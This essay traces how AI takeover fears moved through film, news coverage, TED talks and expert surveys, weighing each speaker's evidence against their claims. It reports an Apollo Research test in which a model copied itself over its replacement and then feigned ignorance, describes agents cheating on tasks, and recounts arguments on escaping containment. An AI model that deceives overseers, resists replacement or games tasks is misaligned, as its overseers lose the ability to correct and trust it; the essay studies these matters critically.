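Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and the *Lighthill 1973 Report* archive page describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a new government programme in the early 1980s. The fall in funding should not be attributed to the television debate, because Lighthill had submitted his report the year before and Michie already expected it to move money away from his laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, adds that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start.

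### Skynet and the singularity, 1984 to 1993

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains very little about how Skynet works. A soldier from the future says that the defence computers "got smart" and decided to exterminate everyone, which left viewers free to imagine any sort of computer.

In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), the robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger says that its processor is a neural net, "a learning computer", and describes Skynet learning at a geometric rate until it becomes self-aware. Researchers had revived neural networks in the late 1980s by using backpropagation to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights, which removed the limit that Minsky and Papert had found. By 1991 these networks could do such things as read handwritten digits. The screenwriters probably picked up a fashionable term. Their line of dialogue, with no technical argument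 behind it, attached the phrase "neural net" to the best-known takeover story more than twenty years before deep learning became news.

Two years later Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave his talk on the singularity at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He based his forecast largely on steady improvement in computer hardware, and thought that superhuman intelligence might also come from large computer networks that "wake up". He did not argue from neural networks either, and mentioned them only once, as a field that would benefit from closer contact with biology.

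Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge replied that a machine far more capable than people would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up would fail. He compared the machine to a person shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge argued that building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. These arguments depend on the machine being far more capable than people, and hardware trends alone could not establish that anyone would know how to build one.

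### Deep learning reaches the front page, 2012

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The margin was very large for a contest in which teams usually gained a little each year. The network had eight layers and 60 million weights. The training method dated from the 1980s, and the big differences were the amount of data and the use of graphics chips made for video games.

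On 25 October, Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft's research division, gave a demonstration that was easier for the public to appreciate. As he spoke English on a stage in Tianjin, a computer put his words on a screen, translated them and spoke them in Mandarin, in an imitation of his own voice. The neural network did only the speech recognition. Rashid said that it got about one word in seven or eight wrong, where earlier systems had missed one in four or five. That is still a lot of errors, but a listener could follow the result, and the Chinese audience applauded.

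The New York Times put deep learning on its front page in November 2012, with Rashid's talk as one of its examples. The story was enthusiastic but reminded readers that AI had disappointed people before. It raised the danger that robots might replace human workers but did not mention a takeover. The results were strong and the claims fairly restrained, unlike in 1958, when reporters had seen a trivial result and heard vast promises.

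### Musk and Hawking, 2014

Two years later, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, neither of whom worked on neural networks, brought the takeover story back into the news. When someone asked Musk about AI at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October 2014, he called it probably "our biggest existential threat", suggested some regulatory oversight and said that "we are summoning the demon". A few months earlier he had recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, which develops Good's argument at length.

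In December the BBC interviewed the physicist Stephen Hawking about his new communication software, which had learned from his past writing and suggested the word he might want next. Asked about AI more broadly, Hawking said that the primitive forms already in existence had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It might "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, he said, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Good had described the same explosion almost fifty years earlier, and the software that prompted Hawking's warning predicted words but could not redesign anything.

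Between 2012 and 2014, "AI" came to refer to something that visibly worked, but no technical advance in those years gave people a new reason to expect a machine that rebuilds itself. A newspaper reader could see a story about neural networks one week and a warning about demons the next, both labelled "AI", and reasonably assume they were about the same thing. This is a guess about readers, but researchers can measure the change in what newspapers printed.

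### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined every article the Times published from 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in total. They extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and ticked any hopes and fears it expressed from a list. The list itself used film references to explain loss of control, which it described as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, with "Skynet" and *Ex Machina* as examples.

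Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied as coverage grew. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Fears for jobs and hopes for healthcare also rose sharply, while complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common after peaking in 1988.

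The loss-of-control trend is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and each counted even if only one worker had ticked it. Fast and Horvitz tested that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI. It caught every relevant paragraph, but about one in five of the paragraphs it caught were irrelevant. Requiring two ticks would have removed the irrelevant paragraphs but missed 41% of the relevant ones. If the error rate is similar for loss of control, some of the 231 mentions are mistakes, although mistakes spread evenly over the years would not create a rise. A program trained on these labels found a similar trend in posts on Reddit, a discussion website, between 2010 and 2015.

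Coverage of AI took off in late 2009, three years before the ImageNet result, which also complicates any account that begins in 2012. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the increase followed early successes with neural networks in language and perception, and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar in California. According to the story, some of them were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had helped to lead the meeting. The Times was therefore getting its takeover worries from computer scientists as well as from films well before Musk and Hawking raised them.

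### Hinton, the letter and the statement, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. One neural network could now write essays and computer programs and pass professional exams, without separate training for each. Anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT, so people no longer depended on stage demonstrations or newspapers to see what it could do.

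Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, both signed it. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs alongside the possibility of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people.

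On 1 May the Times reported that Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest, had left Google. He said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and had not left to criticise the company. He also said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Unlike Musk and Hawking, Hinton had spent his career working on neural networks.

Hinton also gave a reason based on how neural networks work. Developers can train many copies of a network with identical weights on different examples, average the weight changes calculated for each, and apply that average to every copy. Each copy then benefits from the examples given to all the others. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people could all know something as soon as one of them learned it. Brains can't do this, because no two are wired alike, and people have to pass on what they know slowly,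 in words. Hinton's point is specific to neural networks, whereas Good's argument would apply to any machine and Vinge's forecast rested on hardware. It is a reason to think that neural networks could come to know far more than any person, but it does not settle whether they would then escape human control.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose signatures started a lasting argument about the companies' motives. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not mention neural networks. Because it was so brief, people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, but readers were left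 to imagine for themselves how extinction would happen.

Relatively few researchers have studied how all this affected news coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and only about eight of them (3.2%) analysed news media. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) used 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites to compare the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. After the launch, coverage increased tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with danger and relied more on experts and political leaders.

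The study covered a year that ended around the time of the extinction statement, so it provides little evidence about whether the alarm lasted. The study also can't easily separate the effect of the technology from that of the warnings, because GPT-4, the letter and Hinton's departure all came within seven weeks.

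## How do expert talks move from technical facts to warnings or reassurance?

News stories in 2023 reported that well-known researchers were worried about AI. A talk can also explain why, which lets listeners notice where the reasons no longer support the claims. Five talks cover a wide range of views: Jeremy Howard's in 2014, Nick Bostrom's in 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Yejin Choi's in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio's in 2025. Howard spoke at a TEDx event, a locally organised offshoot of TED, and the other four spoke at TED itself, a conference that posts its short lectures online. All five speakers started from facts about existing systems and went on to claims that those facts could not establish. They differed in where they went beyond the facts and in whether they told the audience they were doing so.

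### Howard: from photo captions to most of the world's jobs

Howard is a data scientist who had been president of Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, and had just started a medical company. Most of his talk, which he gave in Brussels, consisted of demonstrations. In Amara's *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*, a transcript, the main steps are:

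1. A checkers program learned by playing against itself, and by 1962 it had beaten a state champion (observed result).
2. Deep learning takes its inspiration from the brain, so it has "no theoretical limitations on what it can do" (explanation).
3. Neural networks recognise traffic signs about twice as well as people do, match photographs to typed sentences and write captions (observed results).
4. One person working with a network sorted 1.5 million car photographs by angle in 15 minutes, with 97% correct (observed result). The same method could ease the world's shortage of doctors (forecast).
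5. Services provide over 80% of jobs in rich countries, and computers have just learned to do that work (a forecast that Howard presented as an observed result).
6. Computers will be "off this chart" in five years, and the change will never settle down, because better computers build better computers (forecast).

Howard went beyond his evidence when he turned to jobs, and he did not tell the audience. He had shown programs that could label photographs, transcribe speech and judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. He then said that service jobs consist of "the exact things that computers have just learned how to do". Nurses do look, listen and write, but they also look after patients, which a program that captions photographs can't do.

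In Howard's own figures, people comparing captions preferred the computer's only one time in four. He said the system was two weeks old and would probably be "well past human performance" within a year. In the car demonstration, 97% accuracy would still leave 45,000 of the 1.5 million photographs misclassified.

Some of the observed results Howard cited were also doubtful. He played a clip of Rick Rashid's Mandarin demonstration and credited deep learning with the speech recognition, the translation and the voice, but the neural network had done only the speech recognition. He also said that a 6% error rate on the ImageNet photographs was better than people could manage, but a researcher who labelled 1,500 of them by hand that year got about 5% wrong.

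Howard often said that these systems "understand" pictures and sentences. In *Deep Learning and the rise of the machines* (University of Bath, 2015), a blogger who thought the talk was great wondered what sort of understanding he meant. Howard partly answered this by saying that people often told him computers can't really think or understand poetry, and that his reply was "So what?" That reply is fair as far as jobs go, because an employer pays for the work, but it assumes that computers can do the work.

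Howard's five years ended in December 2019. By then computers could beat the best human players at Go, but unemployment in the United States was about 3.5%, close to a fifty-year low. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests his claim about jobs more directly than photo captions do. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first, but Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Howard was therefore badly wrong about what computers could do in 2014, but his advice to start thinking about jobs early now looks much sounder.

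### Bostrom: from fast circuits to an escaped genie

Bostrom's talk drew on his book *Superintelligence*. Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* gives the text, which runs as follows:

1. Fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains made everything that people have achieved possible, so another change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences (explanation).
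2. AI has moved from rules that people write to programs that learn, though it is "nowhere near" a human's general ability (observed result).
3. Asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, AI experts gave a median answer of 2040 or 2050 (forecast).
4. Electronic circuits are far faster than brain cells, and a computer can be as big as a warehouse (observed result).
5. Once AI reaches human level, it will probably shoot past it (forecast).
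6. A superintelligent AI with the goal of making people smile might take over the world and put electrodes in their faces (scenario).
7. Nobody can keep a superintelligence locked up forever, so it will have to share human values (forecast), and researchers can probably work out how to arrange that (forecast).

Bostrom hedged much more than Howard. He said of the survey dates that "nobody really knows", and he called the electrodes one of his "cartoon examples". He used the electrode example to show why people should include everything they care about in the goal they give a very powerful system.

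Bostrom went beyond the evidence when he moved from fast circuits to an AI that overtakes everyone. A transistor that switches a billion times a second is five million times faster than a brain cell that fires 200 times a second. But the laptops in the room already had such transistors, and nobody would have called them intelligent. Speed helps only with the right program, and Bostrom had just said that the brain had "algorithmic tricks" that nobody could yet match.

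To illustrate how AI could overtake people, Bostrom placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and the physicist Ed Witten along a line of increasing intelligence, with the last two almost touching. If AI moves along that line, it will take many years to reach the village idiot and then a few moments to pass Witten. He argued in support that only about 250,000 generations separate people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, too few for evolution to build anything very complicated. That is a reason to think human brains are all much alike, but a weaker reason to think that engineers, who are not copying evolution, will pass the same points in the same order.

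So far they have not. In 2026 a Claude model solved two open problems in black hole physics, which is close to Witten's subject, while the best models still got wrong some questions that most people find easy.

Bostrom also became more certain as he went along. He gave good reasons to doubt that people could keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer, because hackers find bugs all the time and talk employees into handing over passwords. He concluded that people should not be confident of containing it, then added, "Sooner or later, it will out." The first conclusion follows from his reasons, but the second needs much more support, since reasons to doubt containment don't prove that it will fail.

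Part of Bostrom's hopeful ending has come about. He thought that listing every human value in computer code would be "beyond hopeless", and that an AI should instead use its intelligence to learn what people value. Language models do learn a great deal about human values from text and from people's ratings of their answers. But Bostrom added a harder condition, that the AI's values must also match ours in situations nobody has checked, and Yudkowsky expects developers to fail to meet it.

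### Yudkowsky: a prediction without its main argument

Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on how to give a powerful AI goals that are safe for people. He told the audience that he had learned only on Friday that he was needed, and that he had six minutes and no slides. The published video runs for about ten minutes. His steps were:

1. Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do (observed result, about the state of research).
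2. At some point, companies will build something smarter than humanity, perhaps after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models (forecast).
3. Scientists have no agreed account of how that could go well, and no real engineering plan (observed result, also about the state of research).
4. Training an AI on people's approval does not produce a mind that still wants good things once it is smarter than its trainers (explanation).
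5. The first attempt that really matters will fail, and nobody will be left to try again (forecast).
6. The AI will find a quick and reliable way to kill everyone (forecast).
7. An international coalition should ban large training runs, even at the risk of armed conflict with countries that refuse (proposal).

The argument depends mainly on the claim about training, which Yudkowsky said he had no time to defend. He told the audience what he would have explained with more time and gave them the title of an essay to look up. He also called his guess about timing "wild" and introduced the outcome as "my prediction", so a careful listener could tell that he was forecasting, but not how he had reached the forecast. He said flatly that if people actually try this, "we are all going to die", and gave no probability to show how likely he thought that was.

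Some evidence supports the claim about training. The agent that ran to the coin's old location, ignoring the coin itself, had learned the wrong goal from examples that looked good. The main dispute is whether the same thing must happen with a superintelligence. More hopeful people expect the faults in each generation of models to show up while they are still small enough to correct. Yudkowsky answered that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in some important way from weaker ones, so earlier fixes may stop working. If he is right, good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence of how later ones will behave, which also makes his forecast very hard to test in advance.

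He used chess to answer people who ask how an AI would kill everyone. He could not predict which moves Stockfish, a leading chess program, would play against someone in the audience, because he would have to play as well as Stockfish to do that. But he could predict that it would win. The comparison answers that objection well, but it assumes the rest of the argument, because two chess players want opposite results from the start. Anyone can also look up Stockfish's record against strong players, but no such record exists for superintelligences against humanity.

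His forecast of extinction had no date and concerned a system that nobody has built, so events up to late 2026 provide little evidence to check it against and do not refute it. His opening claim still holds, although interpretability research has made partial progress.

### Choi: three wrong answers from GPT-4

Choi, a computer scientist, spoke at the same conference. She introduced herself as someone who was there "to demystify AI". Choi, in *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, went through these steps:

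1. AI has beaten a world-class Go player and passed the bar exam for lawyers (observed results).
2. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and outside researchers cannot properly inspect them (observed result).
3. GPT-4 gets simple questions wrong (observed result).
4. Such mistakes are "an unavoidable side effect" of relying on ever larger models (explanation).
5. An AI that makes paper clips and does not understand human values might kill people to use them as material (scenario, which Choi credited to Bostrom).
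6. Giving AI true common sense remains a "moonshot", which nobody will achieve just by making models bigger (forecast).
7. Researchers should teach AI human norms from open data and look for better ways of training it (proposal).

Choi's questions to GPT-4 were easy to follow. She asked how long 30 pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours. GPT-4 answered 30 hours, although clothes dry side by side. When she asked how to measure six litres with a six-litre jug and a 12-litre jug, it gave a long procedure, when filling the six-litre jug would have been enough. It also answered that cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would very likely cause a flat tyre.

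Choi went beyond her evidence when she called such errors unavoidable. Three wrong answers prove that GPT-4 could fail at common sense. They don't show how often it failed, since she didn't say how many other questions she had tried, or what a later model would do. She didn't mention these limits during the talk. Afterwards Chris Anderson, who runs TED, said that the models seemed to be improving at a "breathtaking" rate and asked whether she was sure. She replied that "we don't yet know" whether making models bigger would be enough. That is a more careful claim than the one about the moonshot, but anyone who stopped watching when the talk ended would have missed it.

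Choi was sceptical about what the machines could do but still took the danger seriously. She used the paper-clip scenario to argue that a powerful system without common sense would be unsafe. A listener might instead take comfort from the mistakes, reasoning that something so silly can't threaten anyone.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) is a good test of how much reassurance people can still take from models' mistakes on questions that people find easy. It gave 18 models 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

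A small error rate on single tries can easily become a larger one over several tries. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so this only illustrates the effect. The close variants also address a problem Choi herself raised. Developers can fix a famous mistake by adding similar examples to the training data, and a correct answer then proves very little.

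Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. Choi's examples were all in text, where failures of this kind have become much rarer in three years. This improvement does not settle her argument about size, because it came from changes in training as well as from larger models. But it does mean that the wet clothes example should no longer reassure anyone. The 86% figure is a different reason for caution, because someone who hands an agent a long series of easy decisions should expect it to get a few of them wrong.

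Choi has kept looking for other approaches. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) summarises a panel in Davos that January, where she and Bengio discussed ways to develop AI without relying as much on adding data and computing power.

### Bengio: from a laboratory deception to a loss of control

Bengio had signed both of the 2023 warnings, and by the time of his TED talk in April 2025 he also had experiments to point to. Bengio (2025), in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, covers the first four of these steps, and TwinMind's *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, a machine-written summary of the whole talk, covers the rest:

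1. Within about 20 years, neural networks went from barely recognising handwritten characters to seeming to master language (observed result).
2. An evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model raised the risk that it could help people build dangerous weapons from low to medium (observed result, though the rating is a judgement).
3. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled every seven months (observed result).
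4. In recent studies, advanced models deceived people, cheated and tried to preserve themselves (observed results).
5. A much more powerful AI could copy itself onto thousands of computers and would then have a reason to get rid of people, who might shut it down (scenario).
6. Companies are on course to build machines that are smarter than people and may have goals of their own (forecast).
7. A "Scientist AI" that has no goals could block dangerous actions by other systems (proposal).

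Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the self-preservation study. While working on a task, an AI system came across files stating that a new version would replace it. Its chain of thought contained a plan to copy itself over the new version, and the system ran the command to do so. When a person asked what had happened, its chain of thought included a decision to feign ignorance, and the system answered that it did not know.

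This result is real and disturbing, but it came from one of the tests in which the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs". Bengio correctly told a specialist audience that nobody had explicitly asked the AI to preserve itself, but the instruction made self-preservation an obvious way to obey.

Bengio went beyond the evidence when he moved from this experiment to an AI that copies itself around the world and removes the people in its way. He seems to have signalled the change to some extent, since TwinMind's summary describes the study as a controlled experiment and uses "could" and "potential" for the later scenario. TED's description of the video, which appears in Video Highlight's *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, was less careful. It states that models have already learned to "slip out of our control", although Bengio told the specialists that the models were "not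 really escaping".

That specialist talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), is dated two weeks after the TED talk and covers much of the same ground with more qualifications. Bengio said "we don't know the probability" of the catastrophic outcomes. He called it a "plausible hypothesis" that models pick up self-preservation from human writing. He also pointed out that the doubling every seven months came from one particular family of tasks, and that "nobody has a crystal ball".

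He concluded from the doubling that AI could reach human level in about five years. Five years is 60 months, or about 8.6 doublings, which would multiply the length of the tasks by roughly 380. METR, which made the measurements, estimated that the best model of early 2025 could handle tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Multiplied by 380, that becomes nine or ten weeks of full-time work. But METR counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and most of the tasks involved software. So even if the trend continues, "human level" here means completing ten-week software projects about half the time. The trend has held up well so far. Twenty months of it would turn one hour into about seven, and in late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

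Misbehaviour has not gone away either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bengio was right that the problem was real and would not disappear by itself. But the rates differ so widely that cheating can't be a fixed property of neural networks, and what developers do must matter a great deal.

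The figures also complicate Bengio's later claim, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, that deception and self-preservation turn up more often as AI gets better at reasoning and planning. In Gray Swan's tests, three of the strongest models available had far lower cheating rates than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. But cheating on a task is different from resisting shutdown, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better in one. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs.

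The "safer path" in Bengio's title is also a forecast. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies. Bengio's example was a job applicant who says "I agree with you", perhaps only to get the job. His design would store this as "the applicant says 'I agree with you'", which is true whether or not the applicant agrees, and would train the system to find the most probable explanation for the statement. Such a system could also estimate the chance that another AI's next action would hurt someone, and software could block the action if the chance was too high. Making that estimate requires no goals, just as forecasting rain doesn't require wanting it. Bengio told the specialists that it is "not obvious" that anyone can build this.

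The proposal has since changed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Bengio described how developers could build an agent on top of the honest predictor. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, writes that this answers the biggest practical objection, that customers want agents. He says critics reply that the method may be less sound in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter.

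### What the short format does

The speakers tended to make their qualifications outside the main talk. Choi's most important one came in the questions afterwards, Bengio's were clearest in front of specialists, and Yudkowsky left out his central argument. Lack of time is an obvious reason, since even Howard, who spoke the longest, had less than 20 minutes. But it can't be the only reason, because a qualification as short as "we don't know the probability" would fit in any of the talks.

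Howard and Choi both relied on demonstrations, which showed successes in Howard's talk and mostly failures in Choi's. The results were real, but the speakers had chosen them. Howard also told the audience that he had cut his 15-minute demonstration to three minutes. A demonstration is good evidence that something can happen, but a listener needs a figure, like the one in four that Howard gave for captions, to learn how often it happens.

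An analogy can hide an assumption because it is easy to picture. Choi said that nobody reaches the Moon by making the tallest building "one inch taller at a time". She is right if AI progress is like adding inches to a tower, but that was the point in question. Anderson noticed this and told her that progress didn't feel that gradual to most people who used the models.

Bengio opened his TED talk with his young son reading his own name from letter blocks, then described his grandson playing with the same toys while Bengio tried ChatGPT. He brought up his family with the specialists too, telling them that he changed his mind when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. The story explains why he cares about the risk, and listeners may well trust him more for it, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

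His diagrams had a similar purpose. The designer Stefanie Posavec writes in *AI Diagrams* that the studio working with Bengio asked her for "artistic, emotionally resonant" pictures. They track human and AI capability, human ability to act, and joy. As people hand more work to AI, their own capability shrinks while the AI's grows. Posavec accurately calls this a "scary speculative future". Some of her diagrams appeared among academic papers, and a viewer could easily think the papers support the future she drew, when they may support only the experiments.

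Speakers also gave the audience reasons to listen to them. Bengio described himself as the world's most cited computer scientist and mentioned that people call him a godfather of AI. Choi said she had been a computer scientist for 20 years, and Yudkowsky said he had "more or less founded the field" of making powerful AI safe. Credentials like these are a good reason to believe a speaker about how neural networks work, but a weaker reason to believe a forecast about society in five years, as Howard's forecast showed.

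Righetto (2025) studied this authority directly in *A Linguagem sobre Inteligência Artificial no TED Talks*, a Brazilian master's dissertation. She analysed talks by AI experts, including Choi, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that the force of a statement depends partly on the speaker's social position. She found that the talks often moved between optimism about technology and criticism of its effects on society, such as inequality. She concluded that the way experts talk about AI at TED helps legitimise the technology and influences whether society accepts it. Her close reading supports the finding about optimism and criticism well, but the claim about influence is more of a hypothesis, because she studied what speakers said and not how audiences responded.

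A recording also lasts much longer than the systems it describes. Manchester Metropolitan University uses Choi's April 2023 talk as a teaching exercise about the gaps in AI's common sense "today", and asks students whether any of the examples made them laugh. A student who watches it in late 2026 without checking the date will get an outdated idea of what AI can do.

### Did Yudkowsky's talk help his cause?

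People who shared Yudkowsky's concern disagreed about the talk as soon as it appeared online. One forum commenter, who credited him with bringing them into the field, wrote that he was "not a good public speaker". The commenter feared that his manner made people look for reasons to disagree, and that such a split would be hard to undo. They thought he should improve quickly or step aside for a better speaker.

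Another commenter noted that the audience had laughed uncomfortably but then given the speaker a standing ovation. This commenter thought his lack of polish helped, because it made him look like a scientist warning of disaster rather than someone seeking status. The critic partly agreed, and added that this talk, unlike the speaker's earlier appearances, had not sounded condescending. A third person doubted that the speaker was polarising and asked what the critic was comparing him with.

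Much of the advice was about particular images. One person wanted to drop the "paperclip maximizer", which sounds like a joke to outsiders, and to replace talk of nanotechnology with more familiar dangers such as attacks on nuclear facilities. They thought the chess comparison worked well. Someone who gives talks to teachers found the speaker most convincing when he sounded sincerely angry.

A TEDx channel had posted the recording early, apparently by mistake, and some commenters feared that the logo would lead viewers to take it for a less prestigious TEDx talk and dismiss it, even though the content was the same. The commenters were guessing how strangers would react, and the ovation came from people who had chosen to attend a TED conference, so neither is good evidence of how the wider public received the talk.

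## Do the speakers represent expert opinion?

Nobody chose the five TED and TEDx speakers to represent their field. Pollsters surveying AI researchers draw up a list of them and contact as many as possible, whereas conference organisers want people to come, listen and share the video. Speakers therefore tend to be famous, hold strong views and be available on the day. Yudkowsky, for example, was a last-minute choice. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely but can't rule it out may be closer to the typical view, yet is less likely to be invited.

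The nickname "godfather of AI" adds to the effect. Journalists use it for Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. They also use it in stories about jobs, politics and the end of the world. Even an article about one of Hinton's mistakes has it in the headline, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026). Listeners can't use the nickname to decide whom to believe, because Hinton and Bengio think AI may end humanity and LeCun thinks that is nonsense.

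The people at specialist events are also a selected group. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many people were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AI with human-level abilities is close, and fewer thought AI was practically useless. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a team whose survey of AI researchers found a wide range of views, which the team said were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

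### Is it 5% or 16%?

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited took part. The team asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

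A few high answers can raise the mean far above the median. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%, the median, which is the middle of the ordered list, would be 5%. The mean, which is the total divided by ten, would be 15.9%, higher than eight of the ten answers. Without the two highest answers, the mean would be 4.9%.

Speakers can accurately say that researchers put the risk at 16% on average or that the typical researcher puts it at 5%, depending on whether they want to alarm or reassure people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, gives the mean of 14.4% for a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, but not the median of 5%. It also calls the outcome "extinction risk", although the question included permanent disempowerment.

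Quoting the mean is sometimes reasonable. Someone with no idea which of the ten people to trust should act on something close to the mean, because the person who said 80% might be right. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another random group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the answers should have been no higher, but the median was higher, at 10%. Answers about dates were even less consistent. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could outdo people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Few people seem to have a settled number in mind for such questions, and Grace and colleagues warn that their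 respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Optimism and concern also overlap in the survey. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents put that chance at 10% or more. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction is therefore higher than the typical researcher's, but not unusual. Yudkowsky, who told his audience that everyone would die, is far more pessimistic than most respondents, and LeCun is far more optimistic.

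The researchers may be biased, but nobody knows in which direction overall. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that people who understand the technical difficulties might give higher estimates of the risk, while people who chose to build AI for a living might give lower ones.

### What newer surveys add

ChatGPT was less than a year old when those researchers answered, but their figures are still a standard benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared them with the answers 241 language models gave to the same question. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent.

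More recent surveys mostly cover other questions. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of them may have been worried about cyberattacks or jobs rather than extinction.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The definition of "catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. A speaker who leaves out this definition will mislead the audience, because a 10% chance of catastrophe sounds far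 worse than a 5% chance of extinction.

Researchers can also appear much calmer when asked a different question. According to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential risk was not the researchers' main concern. But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about false information, which is already a problem. A question about people's greatest worry therefore can't support a headline like Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

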